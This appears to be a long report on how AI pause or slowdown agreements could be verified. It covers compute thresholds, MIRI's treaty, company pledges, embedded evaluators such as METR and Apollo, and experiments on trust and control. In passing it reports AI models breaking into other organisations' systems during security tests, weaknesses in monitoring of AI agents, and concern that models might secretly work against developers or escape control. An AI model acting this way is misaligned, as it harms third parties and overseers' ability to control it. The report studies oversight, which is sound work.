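Each layer could in principle check compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The last three require little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. A determined state could probably get around the first three until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as designing tamper-proof cases for servers. The study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

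The disagreement is mostly about how much ordinary AI use would have to stop until better verification tools exist. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. More than a billion people use AI, so a shutdown would be enormously disruptive, and few governments would accept one except in an emergency.

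Some of the tools have reached the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with the token comparison of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the methods and publishes the results, including failures. This is better than having inventors test their own devices. However, Amodo's description of the two projects gives no error rates or costs, and the pilots are much smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

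A larger research community is now forming. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. In November, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches, labeled oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The methods above fit these labels fairly well. Site visits and interviews are forms of oversight, re-running sampled work provides a kind of proof, and chip tracking and network taps depend on infrastructure.

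Shih and colleagues make more modest claims than the other studies. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements the United States and China can both accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. But joint work has an advantage over a purely American or Chinese design, because a government is more likely to trust a sensor that its own engineers helped to design and tried to break.

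### MIRI's treaty and the trouble with counting compute

MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the most demanding design, a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which might take decades. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Member states would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track every new one.

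The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. At the earlier figure of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day per H100, 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in about 23 days, and 16 chips would reach the lower one in about two weeks. The upper limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a limit on training, and the highest limit is 1,000 times MIRI's.

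A low limit makes hidden sites more dangerous. A secret site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. One with 1,000 H100s would need less than a month and would be much harder to see. The treaty therefore depends heavily on tracking chips from the factory onwards and finding those already sold, with intelligence agencies and police helping in the search.

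The limit also becomes less effective over time, because compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better data and algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute. Suppose training efficiency doubles every year (an invented rate). After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10²⁴ did at the start, which is twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, or let it use more compute on each answer. Models could therefore become steadily more dangerous even if inspectors confirmed that everyone had obeyed the limit.

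Lowering the limit every year would compensate for this, but smaller and smaller sites could then break it. MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

MIRI believes that its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, but accepts that they lack the will to do so and that advances in AI could weaken the treaty. The claim is more convincing for chips than for research. A new algorithm may start as an idea in one person's head, and a small group could test it on a few chips, so a government could not tell by counting chips whether its rival was secretly continuing the research. To enforce this part of the ban, which is its most ambitious rule, the treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other evidence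 from people, which are some of the least certain methods.

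## Promises and outside checks among AI companies

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise was meant to prevent a final race that would leave no time for safety precautions.

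### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A rival could rely on this promise only if OpenAI agreed that the rival had the right values, cared enough about safety and was closer to AGI than OpenAI was. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide these questions itself. The timing is fairly definite, with a typical trigger being "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but this is still a forecast, and OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

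If OpenAI went on competing, the rival could not tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise or had sincerely concluded that the rival was careless, so the promise is not a verifiable claim. It fits Baier's account of trust, in which one party leaves something valuable to another's discretion. The rival has to believe that OpenAI means well and that OpenAI believes the rival does too.

The clause is also weakest when a race would be most dangerous, because OpenAI never promised to step aside for a company it considered reckless. If two companies had identical clauses and each thought itself more responsible than the other, both could keep racing without breaking their promises.

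It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles without it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But in June the Charter was still on OpenAI's website and still contained the clause. OpenAI's earlier essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* had presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Until OpenAI says whether the clause is still in force, a competitor would be unwise to count on it and slow down.

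### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. A 2024 version added an exception allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

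Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, went further by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and by dropping the promise to pause regardless of competitors. Anthropic would still delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the danger serious, but only while the lead lasted. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

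AI companies have good reason to make their promises conditional on their rivals' behaviour, because a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, as in the stag hunt. But without accurate information about one another, companies could abandon their promises even when all of them are behaving well. Suppose a company has four careful rivals and, for each one, a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is careless. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. It might then lower its safeguards, which would give its rivals a real reason to lower theirs.

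At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company chose its own limits, so it could keep this promise by setting them high.

Publication was easy to check. A February 2025 list in METR's *Updates* names the frameworks of eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models.) By the end of that year, 12 companies had published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8 to 35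 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52 per cent.

Those grades measure what the companies wrote rather than what they did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against an earlier set of promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A zero might mean poor security or only that the company had disclosed nothing about its security, and a competitor cannot tell which from public documents.

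### Letting evaluators in

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, as banks do with some government supervisors. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to it regardless of what the other companies did, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

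Outside testers used to see a model mostly just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and an outsider who tests only the finished product learns nothing about how well the company monitored the model during that time.

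On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to omit some sensitive information, but it cannot veto what they publish, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially.

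OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a limited task:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models would secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
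| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; can publish only about released models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Under the conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff, decides on requests for further access and can redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and controls the rest of its report. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can say if redactions seriously affected its conclusions. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not learn what they find about it. The full version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

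Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also covers what employees say in conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

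Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but he thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. The criticism seems fair, although OpenAI has agreed to plan a broader assessment with Transluce for early 2027.

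### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has published two sets of findings about Anthropic since the October announcement, which show how much an outsider can learn under different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October but came from an older and weaker arrangement. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

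Anthropic claimed in a report that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that this was probably true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some nonpublic examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

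These conclusions are consistent, because such a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is capable enough to cause one, a 20 per cent chance that it has dangerous aims and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards fail. The combined risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in 1,000. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 20. A rival that read only the verdict of "low" might be reassured without realising that the part of the argument that held up in July will get weaker with each new model.

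METR's second set of findings, on 5 November, came from much deeper access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

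An agreement to slow down would require measuring something close to this, but the estimate is rough. The main calculation gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a company growing this fast had promised to return to its old pace, it would have broken the promise under every version of the analysis, though only barely under one. If it had promised to stay below 1.5 times the old pace, whether it had kept the promise would depend on the method. The parties would have to agree on the method first, as the nuclear powers had to when they argued about seismographs.

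METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, but it means that competitors, who would be relying on METR's conclusions, are the people least able to see why METR reached them.

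Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report suggests how much access to the private one matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic wrote that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public version was not false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and a competitor reading it could not have known that.

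Preparing for an outside check can also uncover mistakes before the check begins. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems on three occasions during security tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

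### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will speak to them, and a dispute about this began at OpenAI before its pilot did. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

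The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that admits evaluators still needs rules about secrets, and an employee could break them while trying to help. The effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right, because someone deciding whether to mention a worrying result to an evaluator will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute involving METR.

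OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. That right does not cover reports to METR, which is a private organisation. Apollo Research's agreement allows discussions with staff, which may make staff feel safer, but the rule about formal confirmation gives OpenAI some control over the outcome of those discussions. A rival that relied on evaluators would want them to have a protected way to hear from employees without the company knowing who had spoken.

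### Could a rival rely on the evaluators?

An evaluator solves part of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it can examine a company's secrets and report only a conclusion. METR did something like this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company showed METR its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also approved what METR disclosed, and did not have to show its models to the other three.

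A rival would then have to trust METR, and Gyges thinks nobody should. He argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them are too close to people at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

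METR's record is evidence that friends of a company can evidently criticise it, though it is harder to know whether they would do so if billions of dollars depended on their findings. METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. In separate three-week exercises this year, testers found new weaknesses in each company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models. It also had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August, so it can probably afford to displease a company.

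Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot turn away its supervisor. The withdrawal would at least be visible, as it was when Russia stopped admitting American inspectors, and competitors could treat it as a warning. That warning is more useful in an open-ended arrangement like Anthropic's than in OpenAI's short pilots, because Transluce's staff will leave after six weeks whether or not OpenAI has something to hide.

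Even an independent evaluator may have no agreed way to check what a rival wants to know. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Verification also needs a rule that the parties agree on. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a rule of sorts, but Anthropic wrote it, and the company had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

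METR knows the secrets of four leading AI companies, which makes it an attractive target, and each company has to trust it to protect those secrets from the other three. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and in May probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

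For now, a competitor could reasonably use these evaluators to learn whether another company takes safety seriously and to catch some exaggerations, but it could not rely on them to confirm a slowdown. None of OpenAI's four agreements covers the company's overall pace of AI development, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is too imprecise to reveal a modest breach. The most useful next step would probably be to give one team the same access to both companies, after both had agreed on what counts as slowing down.

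### Antitrust law, contracts and the Paris Call

American competition law complicates any agreement among AI companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce, which a joint slowdown could resemble. Safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineering profession's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. A company may still slow down on its own, but the companies say they need reciprocal promises, which carry more legal risk.

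The Charter's clause has the same problem. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the "case-by-case agreements" it had in mind would be agreements between competitors. Using METR as a go-between would limit the exchange of business secrets but would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. The companies could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits. An exemption from Congress would be safer. The legal risk is another reason the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the government's help.

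If a slowdown were lawful, contracts could make it more credible. Two companies could agree on a measurable limit, name an evaluator and put down deposits that a violator would lose. Existing contracts bind only a company and its evaluator, and a rival normally has no right to enforce them or to object if the parties change the terms. A rival also could not easily sue OpenAI over the Charter, because it is a public statement of principles and does not require the rival to do anything in return.

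Legislation can turn some voluntary promises into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its attempt to comply with this law and similar rules in the European Union. The penalty is small for companies that earn billions, but state lawyers can demand evidence that a competitor could not obtain. A company can still rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

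The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, includes governments but creates no legal duties. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

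The alerts might be useful, since a company that learns how a competitor's agents escaped can look for the same weakness in its own systems. But as with the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, a signatory cannot tell whether the others have reported everything. The promise of testing is even weaker, because each company can decide for itself when testing is "appropriate", much as OpenAI can decide which rivals are "value-aligned".

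## How each kind of trust scales and what it costs

When METR examined the AI agents of four competing companies in early 2026, each company had to deal only with METR. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had relied on one another's good intentions instead, they would have needed six relationships, one for every pair. The difference grows quickly as more parties join. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parties would need 45 relationships with one another but only ten with a shared inspectorate. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528 relationships with one another.

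The saving comes from sharing an inspectorate rather than from checking itself. If ten governments inspected each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, they would need 45 arrangements. But an inspectorate has fixed costs, so it saves money only when enough governments share it. Suppose that each direct arrangement costs 1 unit a year, each government's link to the inspectorate also costs 1, and the inspectorate's headquarters and laboratories cost 20. With two governments, the inspectorate costs 22 units and direct inspection costs 1. With eight, both cost 28, and with ten, the inspectorate costs 30 and direct inspection costs 45. These figures are invented, but they help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union managed without an international inspectorate for missiles, while the nuclear and chemical treaties needed one.

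A shared inspectorate also concentrates the risk. Suppose each of the 45 relationships has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down in a given year, and the inspectorate has the same chance of losing everyone's confidence. On average, 2.25 pairs a year lose their basis for cooperation under either arrangement. If the relationships break down independently, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one fails but almost no chance that they all do. With the inspectorate, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 45 pairs lose their basis for cooperation at once, and otherwise none do. Mollering (2005) argues in *Understanding trust from the perspective* that institutions themselves become an object of trust once people rely on them.

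### False alarms

The inspectorate's work grows with the number of sites it checks. Suppose it checks 100 honest sites in each round, and each has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm per round is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 1,000 sites, there would be an average of ten false alarms per round. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and the accused party will want a say in choosing the investigator.

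If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one round in ten includes a single cheating site, and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Over 100 rounds, they would raise about nine true alarms and 100 false ones. A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about one and the true ones to about eight. The second check is therefore worthwhile, though it gives the cheat more time.

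### Where trust comes from

The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how Americans learned to do business with strangers between 1840 and 1920. In her 1986 account, trust can come from past dealings, from shared characteristics such as family or religion, or from institutions such as banks and professional licences. Mass immigration, internal migration and the rapid turnover of businesses meant that people increasingly dealt with strangers from different backgrounds. Institutions spread partly because they could support trade between such people.

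Trust in another's goals comes mostly from experience and shared characteristics. Experience takes time, and each pair largely has to acquire its own. A government can learn from a rival's reputation, but the rival's good treatment of its allies is weak evidence of how it treats its enemies. Trust based on shared characteristics forms faster, because people can often recognise them at once, but it excludes anyone who lacks them. The social ties between METR and Anthropic's staff, which Gyges criticised, may have made Anthropic more willing to admit METR. An official in Beijing would probably see the same ties as a reason to discount METR's findings. Similarly, democracies might easily trust one another over AI, but their agreement would leave out China.

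Personal ties still matter where institutions exist. Shapiro's *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust* (2016, first published in 1987) discusses the sociologist Mark Granovetter's argument that trust in economic life comes mainly from social relations rather than from contracts or authority. People who already trust each other also have less reason to build institutions. Zucker and Darby used interviews about collaborations in space science and geophysics to study when scientists set up new arrangements to protect their work (*Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data*). Collaborations that started with more trust created fewer such arrangements, while those with a greater need for trust created more.

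Trust from experience also depends partly on particular leaders. Suppose that ten leaders each stay in office for five years on average and leave at random times, and that two leaders need two years to come to trust each other. Reagan and Gorbachev took about that long to get from their first meeting to the INF Treaty. Each pair would lose a leader at a rate of 0.4 a year, so the chance that neither has changed in the past two years is *e*^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. At any time, only about 20 of the 45 pairs would have had long enough to build trust. This exaggerates the problem for old allies, whose officials and armed forces have habits of cooperation that survive elections, but it seems about right for rivals whose cooperation depends on summits.

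Inspections depend less on particular leaders, as New START showed. The table compares trust in goals with assurance from a shared inspectorate.

| | Trust in goals | Assurance from a shared inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | Often years for each pair, though less between parties with much in common | Months to start counting known objects, years if the tools are not ready |
| Running cost | Mainly meetings, and passing up chances to exploit the other side | Inspectors, equipment and the investigation of alarms |
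| Disclosure | No fixed minimum, but evidence about intentions is sensitive | Enough to prove compliance, which may expose other secrets |
| Number of parties | 45 relationships for ten parties | Ten links for ten parties, but one failure affects them all |
| Change of leaders | Often has to start again | Continues if the new leaders want the agreement |
| Loss when wrong | Possibly everything at stake, with little warning | Usually smaller because of early warning, but as large if the cheating happens where nobody looks |

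Trust in goals involves no inspectors, but a government that wants to demonstrate its intentions has to reveal plans and internal arguments, which are usually more sensitive than the number of chips in a building. It could instead keep these private and rely on its conduct to reassure the other side, though this is slower.

The inspectorate's advantage is also less clear in running cost than in numbers. Nuclear safeguards cost less than €1 million per state a year, which is very little compared with the cost of an arms race, yet members still pay late. Trust in goals needs no such budget, but each side has to forgo opportunities that a less scrupulous rival would take. When the Reagan administration decided not to gloat over Soviet concessions, it spent nothing but probably lost some popularity at home.

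### When checking becomes a ritual

Inspectors can also do all their work and find out very little. The accounting professor Michael Power described this danger in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom judge whether a hospital treated its patients well, so they examined its system for monitoring its own quality, which Power called the "control of control". Some organisations gave the paperwork to a separate department and carried on as before, while others changed their work to suit the measurements. When a scandal revealed that an audit had failed, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

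The same could happen at AI companies. An evaluator might confirm that a safety committee had approved every risky experiment and that all the forms were complete, without asking whether the committee had ever refused one. A company could then improve its evaluation results just by filling in its forms better. Shapiro describes a related problem in which people respond to abuses of trust by appointing guardians, and then have to decide whether to trust the guardians.

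Power's criticism is weaker where inspectors examine the thing itself. At Votkinsk, the Americans measured missiles rather than checking a factory's measurement records, so it is hard to see how the inspections could have become an empty exercise while the machine worked. Counting AI chips is similar. The danger is much greater for claims that a model is safe or that a company has a good safety culture, because evaluators depend on documents that the company wrote.

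One protection is to test the inspectors. If an independent team hid 20 mock violations and the inspectors found 14, the parties would know that inspectors catch roughly 70 per cent of violations of that type. They could not learn this from a record of 500 inspections that found no violations. The inspectors might still miss types of cheating that the testers had not thought of.

### Does control damage goodwill?

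A more direct objection to checking is that it may destroy existing goodwill. In a 2006 article, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld described an experiment in which one player, the giver, had 120 points and could pass any number of them to another, the receiver, who got twice the number passed. Before the giver decided, the receiver could impose a small minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, givers passed 12.2 points on average if the receiver imposed it and 25.1 if the receiver did not. Imposing it also raised the share of givers who passed 5 points or fewer from about 20 to about 50 per cent.

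The minimum forces selfish givers to pass more but may offend generous ones into passing less. Suppose that 20 of 100 givers would pass nothing and 80 would pass 40 points each. A minimum of 5 gains 100 points from the selfish givers, but each generous giver who takes offence and drops to the minimum passes 35 fewer, so receivers get less overall if just three of the 80 do this. A minimum of 20 gains 400 points from the selfish givers, and each offended giver passes only 20 fewer, so more than 20 would have to take offence before receivers got less overall. This fits the experiment, in which strong minimums did not significantly reduce what receivers got.

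Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the full effect. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) reviews several attempts. One, by Hagemann, found that a medium-sized minimum reduced giving by 5.3 points, almost identical to the original 5.5, but it had only 30 givers in each group instead of 72, so the result was not statistically significant. Another, by Schnedler and Vadovic, found slightly higher giving with control. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025), first published in 2012, repeated the experiment four times. It largely confirmed that control makes some givers less generous, but the effect was usually too small to leave receivers worse off. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

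Kessler and Leider then ran their own version with 464 people to find out when control backfires. The giver had 120 units, worth 5 cents each, and the minimum was 4 units. Partners and roles changed at random in every round. Before learning their roles, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the giver would pass 40 units, leaving both with 80. The experimenters varied whom the minimum would bind and who decided on it. The table shows the average amount that givers passed after making the agreement.

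| Version | Other player did not ask for a minimum | Other player asked for a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone decides, and only the giver is bound | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| One player decides before roles are known, and only the other can be bound | 31.9 | 22.8 |
| One player decides before roles are known, and whoever becomes the giver is bound | — | 2.3 lower (not significant) |
| Both must agree before roles are known, and whoever becomes the giver is bound | 19.8 | 22.2 |

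Control reduced giving when one player imposed it on the other alone, did no clear harm when it could bind either player, and seemed to help when both had to agree. In that last case, givers passed 22.2 units when the other player asked for a minimum and 19.8 when the other player did not. The second figure is low partly because givers who had asked for the minimum themselves seem to have punished partners who did not. Mutual consent made control no longer insulting, but givers still passed more, about 27 units, when neither player asked for a minimum.

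The harm also disappeared when the minimum was 10 units instead of 4. It appeared only where the players had already promised to be generous. Without such a promise, control increased giving in the first version. People who often imposed a minimum as receivers hardly reacted when someone else imposed one on them, which suggests that they saw it as a normal precaution.

Although nobody could enforce them, the promises themselves mattered a good deal, at least with only a few dollars at stake. Depending on the version, 31 to 47 per cent of givers passed exactly 40 units when there was an agreement, compared with 2 to 12 per cent when there was none.

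Who does the checking also matters. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that impersonal rules provoke less of this reaction. De Chiara's *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* finds that people react worse to control by their direct superior than by someone higher up. An international inspectorate that applies the same rules to every member may therefore cause less resentment than a rival's own inspectors, even if both carry out the same checks.

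### What happens when the checks stop

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's experiments, published in 2002, were about contracts. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, one player received $8 and could keep it or hand it over. Handing it over tripled it to $24, which the second player could either split equally or divide unfairly, keeping $20 and returning $4. A player who cares only about money should hand over the $8 if the chance of a fair split, *p*, satisfies

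12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 8,

which means that *p* has to be at least one half.

Some players learned that their partner had accepted a binding contract. All of them handed over the money for two rounds, since they could not lose by doing so. When they then learned that the partner had rejected the contract, only about 40 per cent handed over the money in the next round. Among players who never had a contract, about 86 per cent handed over the money at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

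Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that people with a contract credit the contract for their partner's good behaviour, and so learn nothing about the partner. That is plausible, but a partner who rejects a contract after two rounds also looks like someone about to cheat. Both effects probably contributed to the drop to 40 per cent.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern with fines in groups. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, argued that fines lead people to think others cooperate only out of self-interest. To test this, they introduced a fine for not cooperating and then removed it. Participants who had experienced the fine trusted the other members of their group less than those who had never had one. The fine also reduced cooperation when trust had initially been high.

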